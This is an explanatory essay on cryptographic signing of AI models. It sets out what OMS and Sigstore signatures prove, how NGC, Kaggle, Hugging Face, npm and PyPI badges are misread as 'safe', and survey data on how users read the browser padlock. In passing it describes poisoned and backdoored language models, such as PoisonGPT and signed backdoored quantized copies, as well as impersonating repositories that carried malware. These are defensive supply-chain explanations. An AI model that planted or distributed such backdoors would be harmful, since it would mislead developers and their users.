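# Why "signed" is misread as "safe" for AI models, and how to word signing assurances

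## What a valid model signature establishes

A model signature is cryptographic data showing that an AI model's files have not changed since the holder of a particular key signed them. Some companies now attach signatures to the models they publish. Most users see a signature as a word on a download page, such as the "Signed" badge in NVIDIA's NGC Catalog. The catalog is a model hub, a website for publishing and downloading models, like Hugging Face and Kaggle.

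To sign a model, the publisher runs a program that computes fingerprints of the files and signs the list of them. This doesn't require anyone to check the model, and the program would work the same way on one that leaks customers' addresses. But a developer who needs a language model for a customer-service tool might choose the signed one of two similar models because she thinks "signed" means that somebody checked it and found nothing wrong.

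A valid signature protects a model's user by letting her detect changes to its files. Google, which helped write a signing library for models, points out that one team usually trains a large model, another adapts it and a third builds it into an application, sometimes at three different companies and with a model hub in between. Somebody could alter the files at each handover, and a user is unlikely to notice the change by inspecting them, since a model consists mostly of numbers.

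### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A hash alone does not show where a file came from. Many websites print hashes, called checksums, beside their downloads. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that a matching checksum verifies the content but does not identify the publisher, so users have nobody to hold to account. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, writes that a recorded hash shows that the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded it, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes".

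Signing uses a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A program computes a signature from the private key and a piece of data, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the data. In practice, nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

A public key is only a long number, and a user wants to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. Secure websites rely on the same arrangement, according to *Security model and considerations* from PyPI, the Python package registry. The signer is the person, organisation or automated workflow whose key or identity was used to make the signature. Names let people say "Alice signed for foo" instead of reciting a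 key number, according to PyPI's *Attestation internals*.

Private keys are tedious to look after and can be stolen, so Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers "keyless" signing, which still uses a key but doesn't require anyone to store it. The signer logs in to a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the account to a new public key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* (2025) describes this certificate as valid only long enough to sign one model. After signing, the signing program can discard the private key, and a public log records the signing.

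### How OMS signs a model

A model is rarely a single file. Besides the weights (the numbers that training produces), it includes configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine files from different versions, and every file would still carry a genuine signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes this weakness. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) avoids it by signing all the files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), written for the Open Source Security Foundation, presents OMS as an open format that works with models of any type and size.

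1. The publisher's program hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file names and their hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key. One signature covers the whole list.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed for checking in a separate file, the detached signature, which the publisher uploads beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
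5. The user downloads the model and the detached signature and names the signer she expects. Her program checks the signature on the manifest against that signer.
6. Her program hashes the downloaded files afresh and compares each result with the manifest.

Suppose the files f₁ to fₙ have names p₁ to pₙ, and H is the hash function. The manifest M is the list of pairs (pᵢ, H(fᵢ)), and the signature is σ = Sign(private key, M). The user accepts downloaded files g₁ to gₙ if Verify(public key, M, σ) succeeds and H(gᵢ) equals the listed H(fᵢ) for every i, neither of which involves running the model.

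Suppose a small model has three files and somebody has changed one word in the tokenizer file on a mirror (a site that redistributes copies). The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e…a4 | 7c1e…a4 | yes |
| config.json | 05fb…62 | 05fb…62 | yes |
| tokenizer.json | e90b…17 | 3ad2…c8 | no |

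A single mismatch makes verification fail for the whole model. The failure doesn't show whether the change was malicious. If the publisher corrected a spelling mistake in the accompanying notes after signing, the check would normally fail too. In Red Hat's worked example, the user deletes one configuration file and the program stops with the message "Signature mismatch".

"Unchanged" applies only to what the manifest lists. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, the program leaves out files belonging to the version-control system Git by default, and the signer can exclude others. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which covers OMS signatures on "skills" (folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents), says strict verification should fail if the folder contains anything unsigned. It also documents an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option on, a folder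 could pass even if someone else had added a script after it was signed.

### A valid signature from the expected signer

The person who altered the tokenizer file might try to hide the change by putting the file's new hash in the manifest. That fails because the publisher's signature no longer matches the edited manifest. The person could more simply make a new key pair, write a new manifest and sign it with the new key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) gives the two commands that generate a key pair. If the user checks the altered model against this new public key, the signature is valid and all three hashes match, even though the publisher did not sign the manifest.

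Moore (2021), in *Santa's signatures part 1*, points out that anyone can sign a holiday card as "Santa Claus". Red Hat's example, meant only to show how the tool works, illustrates the same problem with real software. The reader downloads IBM's Granite model from Hugging Face, signs it with their own account, checks it against that account and gets "Verification succeeded". The program has worked correctly, but the result is not evidence that IBM signed the model. To check whether IBM signed those same files, the user has to name IBM as the expected signer. IBM's *Signature verification* gives a command that does this by specifying the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service, though IBM still labels the feature experimental.

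Sigstore's *model_signing* software can sign with default settings but cannot verify with them. Its documentation says there are "no sensible defaults" for verification, since only the user knows whose signature to expect. According to Sigstore, users verifying software signed through it must specify three things: which Sigstore installation issued the certificate, which login provider vouched for the signer, and which account the signer used there. These details matter because anyone can set up an installation, and anyone can open an account with many of the providers.

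The signer's expected name has to come from somewhere other than the signature. A user who copies the name out of the signature file and then checks for it learns only that the file is consistent with itself. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises publishers to post the signer's identity where only trusted people can edit it, and cites the Python Software Foundation's table of releases, which lists each release manager's email address. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user downloads the model, the detached signature and NVIDIA's certificate, all from NGC. This is good protection against changes made to a copy after it leaves NGC, but it would be weaker against an intruder who controlled NGC and could replace the certificate too.

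Someone also has to verify the signature. A hub can do this and display the result, but users must then trust the hub or verify the signature themselves. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that users verify in any case, ideally just before loading the model into memory, and that they decide whether they trust the signer before comparing any hashes. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers such as NVIDIA sign with OMS, but that enforcement is still manual when models are downloaded to the servers that run them. The developer who saw "signed" and ran no command relied on the hub for both the existence of the signature and the identity of the signer.

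### Seven claims about a signed model

What the developer would like to know about her model can be set out as a ladder of seven claims.

| | Claim | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The files are unchanged | The signature |
| 2 | This key signed them | The signature |
| 3 | The key belongs to the named party | The identity system: certificates and account logins |
| 4 | The model was made as described | A provenance attestation, in part |
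| 5 | Loading it runs no malicious code | Nothing in signing |
| 6 | It behaves as intended | Nothing in signing |
| 7 | It suits this use | Nothing in signing |

No claim in the table follows from the ones above it. A model may be dangerous even when there is sound evidence for the first four claims, and an unsigned model may behave well.

Claims 1 and 2 rest on mathematics and are as strong as anything in computer security, but "unchanged" means only unchanged since signing. Publishers differ on when to sign. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends signing during training, whereas NVIDIA signs after training, optimisation and packaging, just before it publishes a model to NGC. CoSAI prefers an early signature because an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and publication, but it also sees value in a second signature at publication.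 If an attacker poisons a model before the publisher signs it, the signature will still be valid, because the manifest lists the hashes of the poisoned files. Google makes its case for signing on the condition that the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised".

Claim 3, that the key belongs to the named party, depends on people and institutions. PyPI describes a valid signature as proof that someone had access to an identity at the time, which is also true of a thief who has taken over the account. Sigstore's *Security model* says that after such a theft, its certificate authority might issue certificates to the wrong person. The public log makes this detectable only if somebody watches it. Some signatures are tied even less closely to the publisher's identity. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that where a registry signs every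 upload with its own key, a release that an attacker pushes with a stolen access token is signed the same way as a genuine one.

A signature on the files is not evidence for claim 4, how the model was made. That evidence has to come from a separate attestation, which a guest post for OpenSSF (2026) defines as "a claim about something by someone". A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where a file was made, by which build system and from which source. It can catch attacks that a plain signature misses. Nesbitt gives the example of xz, a widely used compression tool, where a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in the release archive but never put it in the public source code. A rule that the archive must match the source would have exposed the difference. If the backdoor had also been in the source, an accurate attestation would have identified the source containing it without marking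 it as malicious. PyPI warns that an attestation shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it". Frameworks such as SLSA grade provenance by build level, which affects how hard the provenance is to forge.

A further gap with models is that people often run files the developer did not sign. Many use a quantized copy, usually made by a third party, that stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of quantized copies in the GGUF format, 198 of which contained usable files. None recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), so an outsider has no complete record from which to recompute the copy and confirm that it came from the original. The obstacle is often missing information,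 because Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight quantized files from four repositories after supplying two settings that the model pages omitted. Signing the copy would not close this gap because, as they observe, someone who puts a backdoor into a quantized model can sign it "just as validly" as an honest party.

Claims 5 to 7 concern what happens when someone uses the model. Some model file formats can carry code that runs as soon as the file is opened, and such a file can be hashed and signed like any other. CoSAI says that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training and the data. NVIDIA says in its guide to skills, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

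The same guide does, however, tell publishers to scan a skill and deal with the findings before signing it, so signatures from publishers who follow that order will tend to accompany a review. Linux users have long had a similar arrangement with Debian, which, according to Nesbitt, accepts source code only from vetted packagers, builds it on its own machines and then signs the result. Someone who learned what "signed" means from Debian might understandably expect vetting elsewhere. But the vetting comes from Debian's admission rules, and the signing program would also sign an unvetted package. Registries such as PyPI, by contrast, accept uploads from anyone with an account.

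A publisher can also sign a statement about a model's behaviour. CoSAI provides for claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", such as a model's score on a benchmark. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The accuracy of the score still depends on the test and on the honesty of whoever reported it.

Even a publisher who has tested a model thoroughly cannot establish suitability (claim 7), because it depends on the user's circumstances. CoSAI leaves the organisation that builds a model into a system responsible for making sure the system meets its own standards. The developer's signed model might give her customers wrong answers about refunds even if its publisher built it honestly and well for summarising English news.

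## What signature badges and vendor announcements say

The developer choosing a model for her customer-service tool will probably never open a manifest or a certificate. She sees a badge on the download page and may have read the announcement that introduced it. Model hubs and package registries use several such badges, and "signed" and "verified" refer to different checks on different sites.

### The "Signed" badge in the NGC Catalog

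NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, its 2025 announcement of model signing. NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide* gives the start as April. On the website, a "Signed" badge appears in the version menu on a signed model's details page. NVIDIA's command-line program lists models in a table, where the "Has Signed Version" column shows True for signed models.

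The catalog explains the badge in one sentence. On the listing for NVIDIA's *NGC Python SDK*, a software package, the sentence states that the item has a digital signature showing that it "has not been altered or corrupted since its signing". It calls the package an "image", so NVIDIA seems to have reused the text from its container images, which it began signing in July 2023. The explanation is close to correct, but it omits who signed the item, when they signed it, what the signature covers and whether anybody has checked it.

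NVIDIA illustrates the badge with the page for Meta's Llama 3.1, where the missing signer's name could easily lead a visitor to suppose that Meta, rather than NVIDIA, signed the files. NVIDIA signs what it publishes in NGC, and its instructions tell users to verify with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files in this form, possibly after optimising and repackaging them. The developer has to trust NVIDIA on whether they match what Meta released.

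The missing date matters because "unchanged since signing" covers only the time after signing. The date on the Llama page, 14 April 2025, is when somebody last modified the model's entry. A reliable signing date would be most useful if a signing key were stolen, because users would have to tell signatures made before the theft from those made after it.

The badge applies to one version of a model, while the command-line column shows True if at least one version is signed. A developer who sees True and then downloads an older version, perhaps because her other software needs it, may get unsigned files. In the Python SDK listing, for example, version 3.57.2 and all later ones carry the badge, but 3.57.1 and earlier ones do not. Red Hat dealt with the same problem in Automation Hub, its catalog of automation code. Red Hat's *UI*, a development task for that site, specifies a "Verified Badge"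 on any collection with at least one signed version, and a warning triangle if other versions are unsigned. NVIDIA's instructions for finding signed models mention no such warning.

NVIDIA's documents are also unclear on whether the badge means that a signature exists or that somebody has verified one. The *User Guide* suggests the first, since it explains how to find a signed model and then tells the user to download the signature and run the check. NVIDIA's announcement, however, says the badge on the Llama page indicates that the model "has been cryptographically signed and verified", without saying who verified it or when. The catalog's phrase "a digital signature verifying that…" adds to the confusion, because verification happens only when a program compares the signature with the files.

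It is safer to read the badge as "a signature exists". NVIDIA presumably made a valid one, but the badge isn't evidence about the copy on the developer's disk. She also can't assume that her software will check that copy's signature. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but NVIDIA describes signature verification as a separate procedure that the user carries out with other tools.

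A missing badge is hard to interpret too. NVIDIA writes in a security white paper that it has started signing models in NGC, with "the eventual goal of complete coverage for all models", but in the announcement it says it already signs every model it publishes there. Both statements can be true, because NGC also carries software from other companies. A model without the badge might come from one of those companies, or it might be a version from before NVIDIA began signing.

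NVIDIA's other checks on NGC software make the "Signed" badge easier to misread. NVIDIA says it scans all software in the catalog for known vulnerabilities and exposed private keys, and rescans public container images every 30 days. A separate "Government Ready" badge marks container images that have had extra hardening and a security review. The "Signed" badge doesn't depend on any of these checks, but a visitor who knows that NVIDIA scans its catalog could reasonably think the badge shows the results.

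### Kaggle's prototype

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an arrangement that engineers tried on Kaggle, which Google owns, in which the hub handles more of the signing and verification. The author uploads a model as usual. In the background, Kaggle vouches for the author's account, obtains a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, signs the model and stores the signature beside it. Kaggle then verifies the signature itself and displays the result. Users can repeat the check in an online notebook or on their own computers.

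Unlike the same word on NGC, "signed" on Kaggle would thus mean that a check had been completed. It would also cover a far wider range of signers, since NVIDIA is the signer in NGC's programme, while on Kaggle it is whoever holds the uploading account. The design includes access controls so that only authorised people can sign on behalf of an organisation. OpenSSF writes that with these controls there is "no more guessing" whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. This is true only for a user who looks at the account name and knows which account is Meta's. An impostor who registers a name resembling Meta's would also get a valid signature and the "signed" status.

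Signing at upload also doesn't protect the model between training and upload. Mihai Maruseac, the Google engineer who co-leads the signing project, says in the same case study that the simplest way to secure a model is to sign it at training and verify it at every use.

It isn't clear how far the work got. OpenSSF says that it integrated OMS into Kaggle, but also that the Kaggle work was an experiment with a prototype. The security company HiddenLayer helped to develop OMS, and its article *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) says that Google "is now prototyping" it. Neither account shows that the status ever reached Kaggle's ordinary model pages.

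### Commits, accounts and scans on Hugging Face

A badge for signed models would reach far more people on Hugging Face, where Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 18 million users and 3 million models. NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, writes that his company can help improve the site's safety and model evaluation, among other things, but he doesn't mention signatures.

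Hugging Face does not appear to mark models that carry an OMS signature, so somebody browsing the site sees the signature only as another file in the model's folder. The signature mark it documents applies to individual changes to a repository, and Hugging Face's *Changelog* lists nothing about model signatures among the new features from 28 May to 30 June 2026. Sigstore designed its signing library so that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face could build it in. For now, publishers leave the checking to users, as IBM does with its Granite models.

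If NVIDIA brought its "Signed" badge to Hugging Face, the word would become vaguer, because the badge might stand for either NVIDIA's signature or a stranger's. NVIDIA curates NGC, whereas anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload a model.

#### Verified commits

Hugging Face's closest equivalent to a signature badge is the "Verified" mark on commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a repository, the folder that holds a model's files and their history. Git, which the site uses to record commits, lets people enter any author name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user who commits changes under Elon Musk's name and email address. A site such as GitHub then links the commit to Musk's profile.

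To rule this out, an author can sign commits with a private key and add the matching public key to their Hugging Face account. According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, the hub checks each signed commit against the key in the author's profile when the commit arrives. The hub marks the commit "Verified" if the signature passes and "Unverified" if it can't verify the signature. Unsigned commits get no mark.

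Hugging Face tells authors that the "Verified" mark lets other people be confident that commits "come from a trusted source". The hub has checked only that the commit came from somebody with the private key for an account. A person could open an account, confirm an email address, create a key pair, upload the public key and have "Verified" commits the same day. The mark does solve the problem of someone committing under another person's name, such as Elon Musk's, but it can't show whether the real account holder deserves trust. It also applies to a single commit, so a later, unsigned commit can replace the model's files while the earlier one keeps its mark.

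Outsiders have had trouble repeating the check. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an older thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that Git's own verification command gave different results from the website because some authors' public keys were impossible to find. The reply was that Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had not set a date. Unless that has changed, visitors cannot check many "Verified" marks themselves and have to trust Hugging Face.

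#### Publisher badges

Hugging Face also puts a badge on some organisations' accounts to show that it has confirmed who controls them. Impersonation is a problem on the site. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes repositories that used the names of well-known companies, including Facebook, Visa and SpaceX, several of which hosted models containing malicious code. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a more recent case. Somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, word for word into a repository under the account name Open-OSS. The copy reached the top of the trending list and had 244,000 downloads. It installed a program that steals information from Windows computers.

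Publisher badges help against this trick if visitors notice when one is missing. But they give no information about the files, and an intruder who takes over a company's account would also get its badge.

Some people expect more of these badges. In *Request Organization Verification for "Qwen"*, GitHub user myazid asked Hugging Face to verify the account behind Alibaba's Qwen models so that people could "identify and use authentic Qwen models safely". A publisher badge would help people find authentic models, but safe use would depend on the models themselves. This is one request, and its writer left parts of the template blank, so it is weak evidence of what users generally believe.

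Evaluation Cards, a website hosted on Hugging Face that collects models' test results, uses a similar mark and explains it well. According to Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark*, a result gets a "verified" checkmark if the organisation submitted it through its own verified account, and visitors can open a note from the checkmark that explains this. A visitor who doesn't open the note could still think somebody had repeated the test and got the same score.

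#### Scan labels

The scan labels are the only Hugging Face marks that concern what a file might do to the computer that opens it. The site runs every file through a malware scanner at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It also uses outside scanners because some model formats can run hidden code when a user loads them, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. A clean scan is evidence for claim 5 on the ladder, that loading the model runs no malicious code, but only for the kinds of malicious code the scanners can detect.

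Hugging Face uses the word "safe" more freely than a scan can justify. It advises owners to remove a suspicious file from their repository, after which "The repository will appear back as safe." It is a good sign that the scanner found nothing else, but it may have missed harmful code, and it has not tested how the model behaves. A missing label is ambiguous here too, since the file may be queued, being scanned or affected by a scanning error.

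Scan labels and signatures are independent of each other. If a page showed "Verified" and "Safe" side by side, the two words would come from separate checks, neither of which covers the answers the model gives.

### Provenance marks on npm and PyPI

The package registries npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) display a package's provenance. When a maintainer publishes from a supported build service and includes a provenance attestation, npm shows the build service on the package's page and links to the source code and build instructions. PyPI shows the attestations for each file and identifies the publisher, such as an automated workflow in a particular GitHub repository. Both registries check the attestation at upload.

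These marks provide more information than NGC's badge because they name the signer and link to the source. A programmer can read the code, but the mark doesn't mean that anybody has. PyPI's warning that users can't judge from an attestation whether to trust a package also applies to npm.

In June 2026, Hugging Face adopted a related upload method that lets publishers upload from an automated build service without storing a secret there. Hugging Face compares it to "Trusted Publishing" on npm and PyPI, where "trusted" means that the site accepts uploads from a particular workflow. The method makes an account's credentials harder to steal, but the changelog describes no provenance mark visible on a model's page.

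The table below compares the marks with the ladder of claims. Claims 1 to 3 concern the files, the key and the key's owner, claim 4 concerns how the model or package was made, and claim 5 concerns malicious code.

| Mark | Who issues it | What triggers it | Claims it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Signed" badge, NGC | NVIDIA | A signature exists for this version | 1 to 3, once the user has verified the signature |
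| "Has Signed Version: True", NGC | NVIDIA | At least one version has a signature | 1 to 3 for signed versions only, once the user has verified the signature |
| "Signed" status, Kaggle prototype | Kaggle | The hub's check of the signature succeeds | 1 and 2; 3 as far as the uploader's account |
| "Verified" commit, Hugging Face | Hugging Face | The signature matches a key in the author's profile | 1 and 2 for that commit; 3 as far as the author's account |
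| Publisher badge, Hugging Face | Hugging Face | The hub has confirmed who controls the account | None directly, as it involves no signature; it helps to identify the publisher |
| Scan label, Hugging Face | Hugging Face and outside scanners | A scanner has finished with the file | 5, in part |
| Provenance details, npm | npm | The package arrives with a valid provenance attestation | 1 to 3; 4 in part |
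| Attestation details, PyPI | PyPI | The file arrives with a valid attestation | 1 to 3; 4 in part |

No mark in the table supports claim 6, that the model behaves as intended, or claim 7, that it suits this use. The developer cares most about these two claims when she compares two models for answering customers.

### How the vendors describe signing

The companies behind model signing generally define it correctly. The trouble is that they often describe it more generously elsewhere on the same page.

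NVIDIA says in its announcement that if the signature matches, "the model is confirmed as authentic and unaltered", but the description of the accompanying diagram reads "If verification succeeds, the model is trusted". Whether a file is unaltered is a matter of fact, but someone has to decide whether to trust it. The diagram omits that decision, so its description holds only for a user who has already decided to trust the certificate's owner, which on NGC is NVIDIA.

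The opening of the announcement also encourages a broad reading. NVIDIA warns that a single compromised model could damage equipment or harm people, then presents signing as a step towards addressing that danger. Signing helps if somebody altered the model after publication, but not if the model was already dangerous when NVIDIA signed it.

The introduction to OMS has a similar gap. Maruseac and colleagues define signing as a way to check that a model comes from "the expected source" and that nobody has altered it since. Near the end, they write that OMS lets organisations verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness of machine learning artifacts". A signature establishes integrity, and provenance in the limited sense of who signed, but nothing in an OMS file measures trustworthiness.

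A much better sentence in the same article says that teams can verify that the models they are building upon "are the ones they trust". In this wording, the team first decides which model to trust, on whatever grounds it has, and the signature then helps it recognise that model.

Google made the boldest statement, in the 2025 post that launched the signing library. The post recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every use. It says that this "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised. A hurried reader may miss that condition, but the guarantee is too strong even with it. Developers whose training computers are secure might still train a model on web pages that an attacker had filled with false information, or produce a model that invents refund policies. Both models would have valid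 signatures. One could stretch "training infrastructure" to include the training data, but hardly the developers' skill.

Elsewhere in the post, Google is more precise. It lists data poisoning and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads) as risks separate from supply-chain tampering. It says that signatures let users verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers", which is the most a signature can guarantee.

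HiddenLayer's article is unusual in correcting itself. Pearcy first writes that signing provides proof that a model "came from a trusted supplier". A signature can identify the supplier but can't show that the supplier is trustworthy. Further down, Pearcy says that users need to scan models even if they are signed. Scanning looks for malicious code and vulnerabilities, and signing shows that the model hasn't changed since it was scanned. His example is the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which intruders hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network-management software. The backdoored files went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid signature. HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, so it has a commercial reason to stress what signing can't do, but the example supports the point.

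OpenSSF begins its account of the Kaggle work by asking how hubs could ensure that the models they host are "authentic and safe", and then presents signing as the solution. The features it lists all concern identity, tampering or record-keeping, so they address authenticity but not safety.

NVIDIA has used more careful wording. One sentence in its 2026 instructions for agent skills describes signing as a way to check that a skill's folder "has not changed since it was signed", and does not mention trust.

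### Badges as a reward for signing

Vendors have a practical reason to want a prominent badge. In 2023 Google proposed that model hubs add one to all signed models, "guiding users towards signed models and incentivizing signatures from model developers". Publishers do the work of signing, but most of the benefit goes to users, few of whom will look for a signature file. If a badge brings in more downloads, publishers get something in return.

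Google acknowledges in its post that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. The post lists questions users should ask: who published the model, whether the publisher is trustworthy, whether they used safe practices, which data and code went into the training, and whether somebody could have replaced the model with a tampered version. A signature helps answer the first question and part of the last, and Google recommends signed provenance records for some of the others. The post also treats the publisher's identity and trustworthiness as separate questions, a distinction that Google's 2025 guarantee does not make clear. Visitors to a hub see the badge without the post that explains its limits.

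The post's own example, PoisonGPT, shows how the badge could mislead. In this 2023 demonstration, researchers altered an open model to answer a particular question falsely, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled the original publisher's. Google writes that with signatures, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to the malicious actor. It would fail if the user named the real publisher as the expected signer. But the impostor could sign the altered model with the lookalike account, and it would then get a badge under a rule that badges "all signed models". Tracing the signer helps investigators afterwards if the account leads to a real person, but it does little for a developer who chose the model partly because of the badge.

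A badge also works as a reward only if some publishers don't have it. Kaggle would sign every model automatically during upload, so authors would need no encouragement to sign, and the badge would not distinguish careful publishers from careless ones.

### Two meanings of "trusted"

The vendors could reply that "trusted" is a technical term and their critics are reading it in its everyday sense. In computer security, a program "trusts" a certificate if it is on a list the program has been configured to accept, and a "trusted source" is one whose identity has passed that kind of check. An engineer who configures a server doesn't take the word as a promise of good behaviour. NVIDIA's diagram appeared on a website for developers, and its two outcomes, "trusted" and "untrusted", resemble the two branches of a program that decides whether to load a file. The vendors could add that fewer publishers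 would sign without a visible badge, which would leave users with fewer signatures to verify.

This is a good defence of NVIDIA's diagram. It works less well for the OMS introduction, because security engineers distinguish between "trusted" and "trustworthy". A component is trusted if a system's security depends on it, and trustworthy if it deserves to be depended on. People who keep their passwords in a leaky password manager are trusting it, although it isn't trustworthy. The statement that OMS verifies "trustworthiness" is therefore wrong in both the technical and everyday senses.

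Replacing "trust" with its technical meaning does not fix Google's sentence. The guarantee would then be that each user can confirm where the model came from and that nobody has changed it, which is true given Google's condition. But Google introduces signing with the question "can I trust this model?", which it says users should ask when they assess risks, and somebody assessing risks wants to know more than where the model came from.

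The defence also assumes that readers are security engineers, but the vendors say signing is for other people too. Pearcy lists end users and compliance teams among those who benefit, as do Maruseac and colleagues. A compliance officer who reads that a verified model "is trusted" might well record that statement as the result of an assessment.

In everyday speech, trusting a mechanic means expecting the car to be safe to drive afterwards. A developer who understands "trusted" this way will expect a trusted model to run no malicious code and to answer her customers properly, which are claims 5 to 7. The technical meaning goes no further than claim 3. A valid signature supports her broader expectations only if she already has good reason to rely on the signer. If she has used NVIDIA's models for years and found them sound, she can conclude from the signature that this model is also NVIDIA's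 and reasonably extend some of her confidence to it. If she has never heard of the signer, she learns only a name, and the badge on NGC doesn't show the name.

A badge that named the signer would reward publishers just as visibly, so the argument about rewards doesn't depend on the ambiguity. The vendors may be right that most of their readers understand the technical meaning, but none of the announcements cites a test of how people read the badge. The contrary view, that a lay reader takes "trusted" to mean "safe", is so far based on how people ordinarily use the word.

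## How web users read padlocks and identity indicators

Web browsers have shown a padlock beside a page's address as a security mark since the 1990s. The padlock is a positive indicator, meaning that it appears when a check succeeds, and it depends on keys and certificates, like a signature badge. Researchers have asked thousands of people what the padlock means, and some have removed it to see how people behave without it.

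### What the padlock certifies

Browsers have traditionally shown the padlock when a page arrives over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's ordinary protocol, HTTP. Encryption stops others on the network from reading the traffic between the browser and the site, or changing it unnoticed. The browser also checks the site's certificate, which names a domain such as google.com. To get the most common kind of certificate, the site's owner only has to prove control of the domain, which is easy and cheap, according to *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019).

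A padlock means that the browser has an encrypted connection to the domain in the address bar, but the domain may still belong to a thief. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, give the example of irs-enforcement.com. Whoever registered that name could get a certificate for it, and visitors would see a padlock while they paid a fake tax debt. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of chatbots' answers to security questions, reproduces an answer that compares HTTPS to a sealed envelope, which protects a letter on its way to a recipient who may be dishonest.

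The padlock corresponds roughly to claims 1 to 3 on the ladder of claims about a signed model (unchanged data, a particular key and a named owner), except that the named owner is a domain. The padlock protects data only in transit, whereas a model signature stays with the files, so users can check it again years later.

### What shoppers took the padlock to mean

The most detailed study of the padlock comes from Google. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) surveyed 1,880 adults in the United States who had used Chrome in the past week. Each respondent saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar web shop whose address bar contained the padlock, a neutral "tune" icon of the kind that usually stands for settings, or no icon. The researchers made phone and desktop versions of each, giving six conditions of about 300 people. They assigned the icons at random, so differences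 between the groups should come from the icon.

At the end of the survey, all respondents saw the padlock and ticked what they thought it meant on a list. 74% ticked "the website is secure", 70% ticked "the connection to the website is secure" and 51% thought it was safe to enter data on the site. Only 11% expected connection security alone, which is what the padlock means. 59% expected connection security along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections, such as protection against phishing.

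The 11% figure is a strict measure, because the researchers counted anyone who ticked "the website is secure" as overconfident. That phrase is vague enough to cover an encrypted connection, so someone who knew exactly what HTTPS does might still have ticked it. The same answers show that 70% knew the padlock had something to do with the connection. The 51% who thought it safe to enter data are better evidence of misreading, since the data might go to a criminal, though some of them may have meant only that nobody could intercept it.

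Earlier in the survey, the researchers tested whether the icon affected respondents' decisions about continuing with an order. Respondents looked at the shop, said whether they would probably continue with their order, and briefly explained how they had judged the site. The researchers then picked out the explanations that mentioned the padlock or its absence.

| | Padlock | Neutral icon | No icon |
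| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would probably continue | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 23% | 26% |
| Would continue, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |
| Would continue, among everybody else | 63% | about 63% | 61% |

(The "about 63%" for the neutral icon follows from the other figures in its column.)

Removing the padlock from the same shop cut the share of people willing to buy by 24 percentage points. Almost all of the drop came from people who wrote about the padlock. Among the others, just over 60% would have continued, whichever icon they saw.

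The figures for these subgroups need some care because the researchers could not randomly assign people to mention the padlock. A respondent who already disliked the shop may have looked for a reason and found one in the address bar. Respondents also commented more on the padlock's presence than on its absence, so many people who would have relied on it probably didn't notice it was missing.

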